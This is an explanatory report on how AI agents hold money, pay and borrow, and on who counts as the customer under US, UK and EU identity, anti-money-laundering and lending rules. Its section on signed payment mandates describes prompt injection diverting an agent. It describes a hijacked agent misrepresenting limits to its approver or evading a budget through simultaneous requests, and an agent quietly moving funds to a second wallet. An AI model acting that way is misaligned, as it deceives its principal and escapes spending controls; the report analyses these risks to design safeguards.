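# Identity and credit rules for AI agents that hold funds and borrow

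## How AI agents hold and borrow money, and the rules they meet

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and take actions, such as payments, without a person approving each one. In 2026, payment companies began selling accounts, cards and wallets for such software, and in a few cases lenders have made loans to it. Legislators wrote the rules on accounts and loans long before this, for people and companies, which have names, addresses and assets and which a court can order to pay. When software opens an account, spends or borrows, it is often unclear who those rules apply to.

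An AI agent has a principal, the person or company it acts for, and an operator, the person or company that runs it. A bakery that runs its own ordering software is both. When a traveller asks an AI company's assistant to book a flight, the traveller is the principal and the AI company is the operator.

Klungness, Rosenthal and colleagues contrast agents with "autopay" in *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?*, an overview from the US law firm Fenwick. A standing order sends a known sum on a known date, whereas an agent starts from a goal and works out the payments itself. Mills (2026), in *AI and the future of retail financial services*, a review for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, sets out a scale of human roles that ends with the "approver" and the "observer". An approver authorises each action that the AI has prepared, while an observer agrees limits in advance and then watches.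 A user who must tap "buy" before a shopping assistant completes a purchase is an approver, and existing law handles that fairly well. Legal problems arise with observers, because no human decides on any individual payment.

### Three ways for an agent to reach money

In the simplest arrangement, the agent pays from its owner's existing account. Ant International, the overseas affiliate of the Chinese payments group Ant, built its Agentic Mobile Protocol for this. According to China Economic Review's *Ant to let AI agents shop via digital wallets* (2026), the company published the code in September 2026 and proposed it as a possible global standard. The protocol runs on Alipay+, a network that connects ten large Asian digital wallets with 1.5 billion consumer accounts. The person who opened the wallet keeps legal title to the balance, and the agent only has access to it. The weakness is that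 the agent can spend the whole balance unless somebody adds limits.

A second arrangement gives the agent its own card or sub-account in the owner's name. Mercury, a US company that offers business accounts through partner banks, launched Agent Cards in August 2026. Its chief executive, Immad Akhund, said customers had "already been manually issuing" ordinary virtual cards to their agents, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* (2026). Under the controls described in Mercury's product guide, *Agent cards*, only a human can create a card, and that human sets a daily, weekly or monthly limit. The agent can fetch the card number, expiry date and security code and enter them at a checkout. It cannot raise the limit, unfreeze the card or see the company's other cards. The card company Ramp issues similar cards, and Stripe's *Issuing for agents* describes a service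 that lets a business give each agent its own virtual card and spending limit.

An AI agent can use a debit card, which draws on the company's deposits, or a credit card, which draws on a bank's money and leaves the company owing the balance. An agent with a credit card is therefore already spending borrowed money, though the company is the borrower. Mercury tells customers that they are responsible for an agent's purchases just as they are for an employee's purchases on a corporate card.

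Ant International's Account for Agent, introduced in September 2026, extends the same idea from a card to a whole account. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026) loosely describes it as a business account that an agent "can hold". The account seems to belong to the business, with the agent using it under permissions, since Ant checks the agent's identity and monitors its activity in real time, and the business can step in. Ant also promises to cover all losses that occur when the agent is tricked by a malicious prompt or misreads an instruction. That promise makes sense only if the business would otherwise bear those losses.

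The third arrangement uses a self-custodial crypto wallet instead of a bank. A crypto wallet is software that stores a private key, which is a long secret number. Anyone who has the key can sign transfers of the tokens at the matching address on a blockchain (a shared public ledger). In a self-custodial wallet, the holder controls the key without going through an exchange. The tokens in an agent's wallet are usually stablecoins, which their issuers aim to keep at a fixed value against a currency, most often the dollar.

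An agent with such a wallet can pay through x402, a protocol that the crypto exchange Coinbase and the internet company Cloudflare launched in May 2025. When the agent requests something from a web server, such as a data set, the server replies with the code 402, "Payment Required", and a price. The agent signs an authorisation to transfer that amount and repeats its request. An intermediary called a facilitator then checks the signature, records the transfer on the blockchain and pays the network fee. The agent doesn't have to fill in an application or provide a card number.

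Legal ownership is less clear here. Whoever holds a wallet's key controls its tokens but does not necessarily own them. If a company bought the tokens and loaded the wallet, the company owns them. However, no bank keeps a record in the company's name, and Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* that nothing on the blockchain shows who controls a payment.

With some "agent wallets", the platform keeps custody. Ling and colleagues describe platforms that do this and top up all their users' agents from one treasury. In the United States, Klungness and colleagues explain, whether a business needs a money-transmission licence depends on whether it receives other people's money or has meaningful control over how that money moves. A platform that holds or shares the keys could therefore need one, while a tool that only carries out the user's own orders probably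 does not.

The most suitable arrangement depends largely on the size of the payment. Visa, in research with the data company Artemis, distinguishes purchases that an agent makes for a person, such as a flight, from payments between programs, often for a single database query. A card works for the flight, but the query may cost a cent and a fixed card fee would be many times that, which is why stablecoins are used for such small payments.

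### What the rules are for

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a financial firm to identify each customer and verify that identity. They are meant to keep criminals and impostors from using accounts under false names, and to give investigators someone to trace afterwards. A person provides a name, a date of birth, an address and an official document or number. A company provides its registration papers and usually identifies its beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls it. In the first two arrangements, the owner passed these checks before the agent arrived. In the third, there may have been no checks at all, because anyone can generate a key. Gordon (2026), in *'Know your agent'*, quotes Zhuoqun Bian, president of Ant Digital Technologies, on what banks will now want to find out: "Who's the agent? Who does it belong to? Who authorized it?" The industry calls these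 checks "know your agent".

Anti-money-laundering (AML) rules include KYC and continue to apply after the account opens. Firms must monitor transactions and report any they suspect of moving criminal money, so that the proceeds of crime are hard to spend and easy to trace. This monitoring relies on customers behaving in recognisable patterns. If a florist suddenly receives forty transfers from abroad, the bank can see that this is unusual for a florist and call to ask why.

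Payment-protection rules determine who bears the loss when money wrongly leaves an account. In the United States, the main ones are the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its Regulation E, which limit a consumer's loss from unauthorised payments. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade body for US retail banks, credits this framework with giving people the confidence to move from cash and cheques to debit cards and electronic transfers. Regulation E defines an unauthorised transfer as one by "a person other than the consumer" who lacks actual authority, wording that does not fit software well. The regulation applies to consumers' deposit accounts, so a business with an agent card must rely on its card agreement instead. Klungness and colleagues note that the regulation's protections do not extend to payments made natively in crypto, and the owner of a self-custodial wallet may have no one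 to ask for a refund.

Lending rules protect borrowers from bad loans and lenders from unpaid debts. Depending on the country and the type of loan, a lender may have to state the cost of credit in a form borrowers can compare with other offers, avoid discrimination, and check that the borrower can afford to repay. Lenders can rely on credit records, courts that enforce debts, and bankruptcy proceedings, which divide what is left among creditors when a borrower cannot pay. All of these protections assume that the borrower can make a promise and has something to lose by breaking it.

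These rules all assume a legal person, meaning a human being or an organisation such as a company that can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. AI systems have no legal personality, so an agent cannot own the balance it spends, be the bank's customer or owe a debt. When an agent is said to "hold" or "borrow" money, a person behind it must legally own the money or owe the debt, and there may be several candidates. Klungness and colleagues list the user, the developer, the firm that offers the agent to the public and the merchant. Some scholars and companies would rather give agents a legal entity of their own. Until a legislature does so, the rules have to be applied to the person behind the agent, and the hard cases are those where it is difficult to say who that is.

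### How much agents pay and borrow

Outsiders can count payments only on public blockchains, and even there the totals differ widely. *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, by a16z crypto, a venture investor in the field, compares two figures for the same 30 days, $24 million from x402's own website and roughly $3 million from the data firm Allium.

The larger totals fall sharply when the payments are filtered. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain-tracing company TRM Labs, counted $52.7 million paid through x402 on three blockchains between May 2025 and September 2026. He removed wallets that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. He then tried to separate agents from ordinary scripts, which leave the same trace. Under a loose test, which counted payers whose amounts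 were small and varied, agents accounted for 7.5% of that, or about $1.9 million. Under a strict test, the pattern also had to last for months, and the payer had to appear in a public registry of agents or have paid more than one seller. The agents' share was then 0.6%, or about $150,000. Hodge concedes that both tests may miss agents that repeatedly buy one service.

Ling and colleagues examined how much of the money reached anyone outside the payer's own circle. On Base, the blockchain they studied most closely, they found $44.1 million in 136.7 million payments over 280 days to June 2026. More than half of the value went from a wallet to itself or round a closed loop. At most $20.3 million could be genuine trade, and only $187,861 demonstrably reached a service they could name. Faking activity is cheap because facilitators pay the network fees, which Ling and colleagues estimate at about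 $355,583 for the entire record.

The figures from Visa and Artemis fall between these extremes, at $15.0 million in 109.6 million payments up to April 2026, excluding test and circular transactions. Visa puts the average payment at a fraction of a cent, but its own totals work out to about 14 cents. None of these figures is reliable on its own, but x402 has clearly carried tens of millions of dollars at most, and agents may account for well under $2 million of that.

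These figures exclude purchases through an owner's wallet or a company card, which could easily be larger in total because one air fare costs more than thousands of data queries. The 1.5 billion accounts on Alipay+ are a measure of the potential reach of Ant's protocol, not its use. Fortune (2026) described agents' payments as still a fraction of wider commercial flows.

Borrowing is even harder to count, because the blockchain studies cover only payments and banks record a balance that an agent runs up on a credit card as the company's debt. Agents themselves have taken part in so few loans that each can be examined individually.

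Forecasts are much larger. The consultancy McKinsey, whose estimate Gordon cites, expects agents to "orchestrate" as much as $5 trillion of consumer spending by 2030. That verb can cover purchases that a person still approves and pays for, so the forecast could come true without agents controlling $5 trillion. One in five UK adults told researchers for the Mills review that they are open to AI making decisions for them, but that doesn't mean they have already let AI spend their money.

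### Whether an agent needs money of its own

PYMNTS's *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026) argues that large companies can avoid most of the difficulty by giving an agent permission to spend without moving money to it. Under this arrangement, the treasury keeps the company's cash in one place and authorizes the agent to create approved obligations within limits on amount, purpose and counterparty. The choice between card, bank transfer and stablecoin is a detail settled at the time of each payment.

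Anchorage Digital's *Who Banks the Agents?* takes the opposite view, arguing that every new kind of economic actor has eventually needed a bank. Anchorage is a crypto bank with an obvious interest in the answer. It offers the joint-stock corporation as a precedent, but the precedent is weaker than it looks because agents lack the legal status that let banks lend to corporations, which the law treated as persons that could owe money.

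The permission argument seems right for the first two arrangements, and Mercury's cards are close to a working version of it. It fits the third less well. A self-custodial wallet has no bank behind it to release funds on request, so somebody must load it before the agent can pay. The agent then controls real money, even though it owns none, and a company can keep that balance small but not at zero.

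A hypothetical small design firm can serve as the test case for each rule. It runs a purchasing agent that buys stock images, fonts and computing time, so the firm is both principal and operator. The agent controls a self-custodial wallet that the firm has loaded with $5,000 in stablecoins. It may spend up to $500 per payment and $2,000 per month, and it can draw on a $2,000 credit line from an online lender. How much the firm could lose depends on how those caps are enforced. If the wallet's code enforces them, a thief who copies the key can take $2,000 in a month. If they exist only in the agent's instructions, the same thief can empty the wallet at once. A thief who takes over the agent can also draw on the credit line, which puts $7,000 at risk.

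## Who the customer is when an agent opens an account

Before a bank opens an account, it has to decide who its customer is. Under US, UK and EU rules, if an agent fills in the application, the customer is the person or company behind the agent. The rules agree less on whether the bank must also find out about the agent, and they barely cover crypto wallets that an agent creates by itself.

### What a bank must collect, verify and record

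*Customer identification program requirements for banks*, a rule in the US government's online code of regulations (eCFR), requires a US bank to obtain a customer's name, address, identification number and, for an individual, date of birth before opening an account. A company gives a physical location and its taxpayer number.

The bank then verifies these details within a reasonable time after the account opens. It can use documents, such as a driver's licence for a person or certified articles of incorporation for a company. It can also verify the details without documents, for instance by comparing them with a credit bureau's file or a public database. It must form a reasonable belief that it knows who the customer is. It also checks the customer against government lists of suspected terrorists. It keeps the identifying details for five years after the account closes, and its verification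 records for five years after making them.

No step in this sequence requires a human to appear. A capable agent could enter a company's name and taxpayer number, upload its articles of incorporation, and answer the bank's follow-up questions by email.

When the customer is a company, the bank must also identify its beneficial owners. *Exceptive Relief from Requirement to Identify and Verify Beneficial Owners* (2026), an order from the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), restates the rule that the bank records each individual who owns 25% or more of the company, plus one individual with significant responsibility for running it. If five founders each own a fifth of the design firm, none of them reaches 25%, and the bank may record only a manager.

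Both tests refer to individuals, so the bank needs a person's name even from a company whose software makes most of the decisions. An agent can prepare the form, but the individual who supplies the information must certify that it is accurate.

Since 2018, banks had generally needed to identify a company's owners each time it opened an account, even if they had done so recently. Under the order, from February 2026 they need to do so only for the first account, when they learn facts that cast doubt on the earlier information, or when their own risk procedures call for it. The identification rule has a similar exception for existing customers whose identity the bank already knows. A company that gives each of its twenty agents a separate account at its usual bank may therefore go through no new identity check.

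When a bank's risk procedures require a refresh, the company can confirm, verbally or in writing, that the old information is still correct. The order does not specify who at the company must confirm it. An agent that handles the company's correspondence could plausibly do so, and the bank would have no evidence that a human had read the question.

In November 2026 FinCEN proposed making the relief permanent. According to the law firm WilmerHale's summary, *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026), the proposal would also stop banks from accepting an individual taxpayer identification number in place of a beneficial owner's Social Security number, and confirm that banks may ask about immigration status and work authorisation where other risks justify it. All three changes concern human owners, not software. Comments are due by 19 January 2027.

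The UK's Money Laundering Regulations 2017 set out much the same steps. A bank obtains and verifies a company's name, registration number and registered office, and takes reasonable steps to learn who its directors are. The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, which applies from 10 July 2027, will replace differing national rules with one directly binding text. Someone who owns exactly 25% of a company is a beneficial owner under the US rule and the new EU one, but the UK test requires more than 25%.

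### Why the agent cannot be the customer

FindLaw's *§ 31.1020.100 Definitions* reproduces the US definition of a customer as "a person that opens a new account". The definition of "person" in eCFR covers individuals, corporations, partnerships, trusts, various unincorporated groups, Indian Tribes and, lastly, "all entities cognizable as legal personalities". An AI agent is none of these today. If a legislature gave agents legal personality, though, they would fall under the last category without any change to the banking rule.

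When an individual opens an account for an entity that is not a legal person, such as a civic club, the rule treats that individual as the customer. The same applies when a parent opens an account for a child. Even if an agent counted as such an entity, the customer would still be the human being who opened the account for it.

A power of attorney is the closest parallel to what an AI agent does. In FinCEN's *Interagency Interpretive Guidance on Customer Identification Program Requirements*, US regulators call someone who opens an account for a competent adult under such a power "merely an agent" and treat the named owner as the customer. The design firm is legally competent, so its purchasing software can have at most the attorney's role, and the firm is the customer even if no employee handles the application.

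The guidance lets banks accept weak evidence of a person's identity. It allows a schoolchild who opens a savings account to be the customer, and suggests that the bank check a student card or ask the teacher. An agent cannot be the customer, however strong its documents, because it is not a person.

Putting the agent's name on a sub-account doesn't make the agent the customer either. In certain employee benefit plans, an employer opens the main account and a sub-account carries an employee's name. Under the guidance, the employee is not the customer as long as the plan keeps the employee's dealings with the account within narrow limits. A program named on a sub-account can likewise fall outside the definition.

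An agent does not qualify as a customer under UK or EU law either. In UK legislation, the word "person" includes companies and unincorporated bodies of people, but not software. The EU regulation lists what a bank must obtain from natural persons, legal entities, trustees and other organisations with legal capacity, and an agent fits none of these categories.

Deciding whether the customer is the principal or the operator is harder when they are different parties. Suppose an AI company keeps its users' money in one bank account and its assistants spend from it. US guidance does not require a bank to identify the people who benefit from trust, escrow or similar accounts. If the pooled account counts as one of these, the bank identifies the AI company and may never learn the users' names. The new EU regulation is stricter, since it requires a bank to identify any natural person for whose benefit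 someone else conducts a transaction. That could include a traveller whose assistant pays from the AI company's account.

### The duty to check who acts for a customer

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets anti-money-laundering standards for most of the world. These standards require a bank to check that "any person purporting to act on behalf of the customer" has the authority to do so, and to identify that person and verify their identity. The UK regulations and the new EU regulation include this duty. The US identification rule is narrower and requires a bank to look at signatories and others with control over a company's account only when the bank's risk assessment calls for it and the bank cannot verify the company's identity by the usual methods.

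Read literally, the duty does not cover software. The FATF defines a legal person as an entity that can establish a permanent customer relationship with a financial institution or otherwise own property, and an agent can do neither. But the duty's purpose is a reasonable argument for applying it to agents too. A UK bank checks a bookkeeper who will make payments for a company because she could misuse the account, and an agent with the same access could do as much damage in less time.

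Only one of the duty's two parts suits software, which is a problem for the argument. A bank can sensibly ask whether the design firm authorised its agent and up to what amount. Verifying the agent's identity is much harder, because thousands of companies may use the same AI model, so the model's name does not identify a particular agent. The UK regulations also require evidence of identity from a source independent of both the representative and the customer, so the firm's own description of its software would not be enough. To address this, the industry proposes a digitally signed credential for the agent.

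The company that supplies the software is a legal person, so the bank could at least identify it. Whether the duty applies depends on what the company does. If the design firm rents an AI model and runs the agent itself, the supplier doesn't deal with the bank and, like the maker of the firm's accounting software, doesn't act for the firm. But an AI company that connects its assistant directly to a traveller's bank presents itself to the bank and says it has the traveller's permission, which looks very much like purporting to act for a customer. UK and EU law already require a licence for businesses that start payments from accounts held elsewhere.

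This reasoning does not apply to an assistant that logs in through a web browser with the traveller's password. The login appears to the bank to come from the traveller, and nobody has claimed to be acting for anyone else.

For the design firm, then, the duty probably covers the employee who applies for the account, but not the agent or its supplier. A UK or EU bank would identify her and check her authority. If she leaves the firm a year later and the agent keeps spending, the file will name someone no longer involved in the payments until somebody updates it.

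### Wallets that no provider opens

No institution takes part when an agent generates the key to a self-custodial wallet, so none has a duty to identify the owner. Some people see this as an advantage. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the two technologies, suggests that agent payments in crypto could avoid "the human-ownership model of traditional financial infrastructure". It also concedes that crypto is not yet widely used for payments and has yet to be shown to serve agents better than centralised alternatives. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of agent security, describes OpenClaw, open-source software that lets an AI model control private keys directly. Such an agent could generate a second wallet and move money into it without its principal noticing.

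Owners may avoid identity checks here, but someone in the chain could still have duties as a financial business. In the United States, the distinction dates from FinCEN (2013), which divided people dealing in virtual currency into users, exchangers and administrators. A user obtains the currency to buy goods or services. Orrick's *FinCEN Issues Guidance on Virtual Currencies* (2013), a law firm's summary, defines an exchanger as someone who exchanges virtual currency for money or other virtual currency as a business. An administrator issues a virtual currency as a business and has the authority to redeem it.

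Exchangers and administrators are generally money transmitters, a type of "money services business", so they must register with FinCEN, keep records and report suspicious activity. Users have none of these duties. The design firm is a user because its agent spends the firm's own stablecoins on fonts and images for the firm. The agent's autonomy shouldn't change this, because the test depends on whose money it is and what the payment is for.

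In 2019 FinCEN applied the distinction to different kinds of wallet. With a hosted wallet, a company stores and transfers tokens for its customers. Jones Day's *FinCEN Consolidates Guidance* (2019) explains that the company is the money transmitter, the wallet is the account and the wallet's owner is the accountholder. According to JD Supra's *FinCEN Issues Convertible Virtual Currency Guidance and Advisory*, a person who pays from an unhosted (self-custodial) wallet is not a money transmitter if they are buying goods or services for themselves.

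The newest US proposal deliberately leaves this gap open. FinCEN's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026), issued in June with four banking regulators, would require licensed stablecoin issuers to identify their customers much as banks do. But an "account" would mean a formal relationship with the issuer. Holding the issuer's coins would not create an account, nor would a transfer that involves the issuer only through its smart contract, the blockchain program that records who has which coins. The proposal's examples of activity outside the rule include sending stablecoins from a self-hosted wallet to a vendor, as the design firm's agent does.

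The regulators judged that a duty to identify strangers who transfer coins to each other would be "nearly impossible" to implement and could cripple the industry. Issuers do not receive identifying information in these transfers, and the duty would cover users all over the world. Redeeming coins directly with the issuer, however, could create an account. The issuer would then need an identified customer with a physical address, and the proposal rules out post-office boxes and virtual offices. An agent could send the redemption request, but the design firm would have to be the customer.

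International standards are similar. The FATF places duties on businesses that exchange, transfer or safeguard crypto for other people, so they don't apply to a company spending its own tokens. The FATF is still concerned about the result, and in June 2025 it reported that most illicit activity on blockchains now involved stablecoins. The new EU regulation bans crypto businesses from keeping anonymous accounts, but its preamble exempts providers of self-hosted wallets that cannot access or control those wallets.

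For transfers above €1,000 between an exchange and a customer's own self-hosted wallet, EU law requires the exchange to verify that the customer owns or controls the wallet. Exchanges commonly do this with a signed message or a small test transfer. An agent with the wallet's key can provide either, so passing the check proves access to the key but does not show whether a human has it.

### When an operator must register

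The design firm would no longer be just a user if its agent began buying fonts for other studios with their money. US rules define money transmission as accepting funds, or value that substitutes for them, from one person and sending them to another person or place by any means. The definition in the eCFR covers anyone who does this business substantially in the United States, wherever they are located and whether or not they do it regularly. It exempts an individual who does it infrequently and not for profit, so a hobbyist who once lets a friend's purchase go through her agent does not have to register.

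An operator that serves paying customers has fewer ways to avoid being classed as a money transmitter. One exemption covers a business that moves funds only as an integral part of selling another product. Suppose an operator sells market reports for $200 each and its agent buys the data for them. The customer is paying for a report, so the operator has a good case for the exemption. If the operator instead takes $200 and forwards $190 to sellers the customer picked, moving the money is most of the service and its case looks weak.

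Whether an operator is a money transmitter also depends on who controls the keys. Covington's *FinCEN Issues Guidance to Synthesize Regulatory Framework for Virtual Currency* (2019) describes wallets that need a second key besides the owner's. A provider that only creates such wallets and adds the second key is not a money transmitter, because it does not accept and transmit value. Coin Center, a crypto policy group, welcomed the guidance and had long argued that such providers cannot move customers' funds on their own. An operator can therefore stay outside the federal definition if its agents never pay without the customer's key. But this removes much of the autonomy people want from agents, unless the customer automates their own signature too.

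The answer is less clear when nobody can read the key. Allen and colleagues describe trusted execution environments, isolated parts of a chip that can hide a program and its data. If an agent generates its key inside one, even the server's operator may be unable to copy it. The operator could then say it does not control the money, although it may still be able to switch the agent off.

FinCEN's 2019 guidance partly answers this question by treating the owner-operator of a crypto cash machine as a money transmitter, even though the machine handles the transactions. It applies the same reasoning to decentralised applications, programs that run on a blockchain, and concludes that the definition of money transmitter can cover the program, its owners or operators, or both. That wording comes close to treating software as a regulated party. But a program cannot register or pay a fine, so in practice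 FinCEN would have to pursue whoever owns or runs it. An operator that earns fees from an agent it cannot fully control would be an obvious target.

Registering with FinCEN would not subject an operator to all the customer checks required of banks. FinCEN's stablecoin proposal explains that money transmitters are not required to have a customer identification programme like the one banks need. They must have procedures for verifying customers' identity, and more specific duties begin with transfers over $3,000. An agent that pays a cent per database query would never reach that figure in a single transfer. Registration also doesn't settle whether an operator needs state licences, which Klungness and colleagues list as an open question for agent payments.

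### What each provider learns about the design firm

The design firm could have let its agent pay from the firm's existing bank account, or given it a card, instead of loading a wallet with $5,000. The table compares what the companies involved would learn in each case under US rules.

| Arrangement | Provider | What it learns | What it may never see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing account | The firm's bank | The firm's name, address and taxpayer number, its larger owners and one manager | That software is giving the instructions, and the limits the firm gave it |
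| Agent card | The card company and its partner bank | The same facts, plus which card the agent uses and the card's limit | Which AI model runs the agent, who supplies it and what the firm told it to buy |
| Self-custodial wallet | The exchange that sold the stablecoins | The firm's identity and the wallet's address | That an agent controls the key |
| Self-custodial wallet | The stablecoin issuer | The wallet's address, balance and transfers | The firm's name |
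| Self-custodial wallet | The font seller | The address that paid and the amount | The firm's name, unless the seller asks for it |

The card provides the most information about the agent because of how companies such as Mercury designed their products. No identification rule requires a bank to ask whether software will use a card.

The exchange is the only company that connects the firm to the wallet's address. If a client had paid the firm in stablecoins directly to the wallet, no exchange would have been involved, and none of the providers in the table would know whose money it was. The firm's own books might be the only record. To find the owner, an investigator would have to work backwards from the payments.

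The duties of the lender behind the $2,000 credit line depend on what kind of company it is. Under the US guidance, a bank loan account opens when the bank enters into an enforceable agreement to lend. If an online lender acts as a bank's agent, the bank must make sure that the lender carries out the bank's identity checks. A non-bank lender may have no duty to check identity, because the federal definition of a "loan or finance company" covers only residential mortgage lenders and originators. It would probably identify the firm anyway, since it needs to know who owes the money. But it could record the borrower as an ordinary design firm and leave out the software that decides when to borrow.

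## How an agent proves its identity and its authority

Suppose the font seller receives an order for $480 from a program that gives the design firm's name. The firm passed an exchange's identity checks when it bought its stablecoins, but the seller took no part in those checks. The seller wants to know whether the program acts for the firm and whether the firm allowed it to spend $480. An employee could show a company card or ask the seller to phone the office, but a program needs evidence that the seller's software can check. Most current schemes use digital signatures for this.

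*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that only 21.9% of organisations treat their AI agents as having identities of their own. Another 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are passwords for programs. These organisations may be unable to tell afterwards which agent made a payment.

### From a verified owner to a signed payment

A digital signature depends on a private key, like the one that controls a crypto wallet, and a linked public key that anyone may see. The owner's software computes the signature from the private key and the message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches both the key and the message. If somebody changes $480 to $4,800 in a signed message, the check fails. A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the message and that whoever signed it had the private key. It doesn't show that the message is true, or that the signer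 was the key's rightful owner.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, uses signatures at nearly every step. According to AP2's *Agent Authorization*, the process begins with a principal whose identity somebody has already verified. An outside body, such as a card issuer, can give the principal a digital credential that sellers trust. Alternatively, sellers can trust the company that provides the agent to obtain the principal's consent. This second option is simpler to set up, but each seller must decide which providers to trust.

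The agent has its own key pair. It drafts a mandate, a record of what it may buy and how much it may spend, and an employee of the firm reviews the draft on a "trusted surface", such as a confirmation screen. This screen must run on ordinary code, without an AI model. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* treats every agent as a potential attacker, on the grounds that preventing prompt injection is infeasible. In a prompt injection, instructions in text that the agent reads, such as a web page, divert it from its task. If a diverted agent controlled the screen, it could show the employee one set of limits and have her sign another.

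Once she approves the draft, the software behind the screen signs the mandate, which includes the agent's public key. That signature links the firm, the agent and the limits. A thief who copies the mandate cannot use it without the agent's private key.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* splits the mandate into a checkout mandate, which covers the goods and goes to the seller, and a payment mandate, which covers the money and goes to the companies that supply and process the payment. Once the agent has chosen its fonts, the seller signs a description of the order, and the agent signs a final version of both mandates for that order. The final payment mandate contains a hash of the seller's description, which is a short code computed from the text. If the text changes, so does the hash, and this stops a thief from attaching the firm's $480 approval to a different order.

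The companies that receive the mandates check the signatures and compare the purchase with every limit that applies. If their software doesn't recognise a type of limit, they must treat the check as failed. They return a signed receipt whether they accept or refuse. The mandates and receipts form a log that the firm can use in a dispute, although AP2 doesn't specify how long anyone must keep it.

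The remaining step is revocation, which means withdrawing a mandate before it expires. AP2's authorisation rules contain no procedure for this and rely on expiry instead. The specification recommends that a mandate for unsupervised purchases last only as long as the task requires, and the mandate in the published example lasts one hour. That suits an agent waiting for concert tickets to go on sale, but the design firm wants its agent to buy things all month, and a thief who stole a month-long mandate could use it for up to a month.

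### The fifth payment

The firm allows $500 per payment and $2,000 per month. AP2's *Payment Mandate* has an amount range for the first limit and a budget for the second. To apply the budget, the checker adds the new payment to everything the agent has already spent under the mandate and refuses the payment if the total exceeds the maximum.

If the agent makes $480 payments, the total after four is $1,920. The fifth would bring it to $2,400, so the checker refuses it, even though $480 is below the $500 limit and the firm still has $80 left for the month.

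AP2's budget covers the whole life of a mandate, so the firm has to sign a new $2,000 mandate each month. It must also choose "on demand" as the payment frequency, because "monthly" appears to allow only one payment a month. The units could also cause mistakes. AP2 defines the limit on a single payment in cents, so $500 becomes 50,000, but the budget in its example is written as 1000.00, which looks like dollars. A checker that read 50,000 as dollars would not enforce the $500 limit.

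A budget is also harder to enforce than a limit on each payment, because somebody has to keep a running total. If the agent can pay through two providers that don't share their totals, it can spend $2,000 through each. Simultaneous requests can also break the budget at a single provider. If the agent has spent $1,440 and sends two $480 requests at the same moment, the provider may check both against the old total. Each then appears to bring the total to $1,920, so both pass. Under AP2, agents are not supposed to reuse a mandate in this way while a request is pending, but an agent under an attacker's control could ignore that rule. The provider therefore needs to set money aside for the first request before it considers the second.

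Some products don't enforce budgets yet. Farigate, which sells software for checking agents' requests, says in its documentation that its AP2 checker records a budget but does not yet apply it, so the fifth payment would pass. Dakota, a payments company, offers more than AP2 requires. Its mandates can limit spending per payee as well as overall, and they count scheduled payments, so a payment due next month counts towards next month's limit.

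The firm's self-custodial wallet has a more basic problem, because the agent controls its key and can send tokens to any address without showing anyone a mandate. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, recommends putting the fixed limits as close to the wallet as possible. The wallet's code can then enforce spending caps, approved payees and the firm's right to revoke access even if the agent's software misbehaves. The firm keeps the main key and gives the agent a session key, which is temporary and has limited powers. Questions that need judgement, such as whether a font suits the project, are handled outside the wallet.

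### What other schemes prove

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol deals with the narrower problem of helping an online shop tell customers' agents apart from malicious bots, many of which visit the same pages. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* describes how an approved agent signs its request and the shop checks the signature with the agent's public key. The shop also checks the agent against Visa's registry of approved agents, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*. The request shows whether the agent is there to look at a product or buy it and whether the customer already has an account with the shop, and it can include payment details. The font seller would learn that Visa had approved the agent, but not that the design firm had set a monthly limit or how much of it was left.

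Mastercard's Agent Pay works similarly. Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce* explains that both card networks built on Web Bot Auth, a method for signing web requests. Shops previously identified bots by their network address and the software name they gave, and a bot can fake both. A Web Bot Auth signature is harder to fake, and a thief cannot record a signed request and resend it later.

Mastercard has a separate scheme for proving the customer's permission, called Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google to work with AP2. In April, the FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry body behind passkeys, began work on common standards that draw on both. Members from Visa and Mastercard chair the group that will write the payment specifications, which makes the card networks more likely to adopt them. The standards may still not suit sellers who take only stablecoins.

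ERC-8004 is a design for public registries on the Ethereum blockchain, where an agent's operator can register it, describe its services and collect feedback from others who have dealt with it. In two 2026 studies that Gong cites, Xiong and colleagues found that many entries were placeholders with no active agent behind them, and Mafrur and Khusumanegara found many registrations but little evidence of agents at work. Feedback is also open to a Sybil attack, in which one party creates many identities and uses them to praise its own agent. A registry entry gives an agent a lasting identifier, but the font seller would still need proof that the design firm owned the agent and had allowed the purchase.

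The OpenID Foundation, which maintains standards for online logins, starts from OAuth, the system that lets a person give an app limited access to an account without sharing a password. Under ordinary OAuth, an agent may use the customer's own access token, so its actions appear in the service's records as if the customer had acted in person. Under the foundation's "on-behalf-of" method, the token identifies the customer and the agent separately. Another of its methods sends an approval request to the customer's phone. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that this method can keep up with autonomous agents. An employee could easily approve four font purchases a month, but not thousands of one-cent database queries.

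The US standards institute NIST is at an earlier stage. Its February 2026 concept paper lists five areas for work, including how agents prove who they are and how to control prompt injection. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the paper gives companies no instructions for building anything.

These schemes overlap, but a credential from one may be useless in another. Otsuka and colleagues found that products use incompatible formats, trust different issuers and describe delegated authority in different ways. AP2 reduces the risk by requiring a checker to refuse any mandate with a limit it cannot read, but honest agents will sometimes have their mandates refused as a result. Gordon reports that Ant International, Mastercard and Visa began work in September 2026 on a framework that would let card networks, digital wallets and marketplaces recognise trusted agents from other systems. They are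 working through BuildFin.ai, a platform that Singapore's central bank convenes.

### Know-your-agent checks and the first pilots

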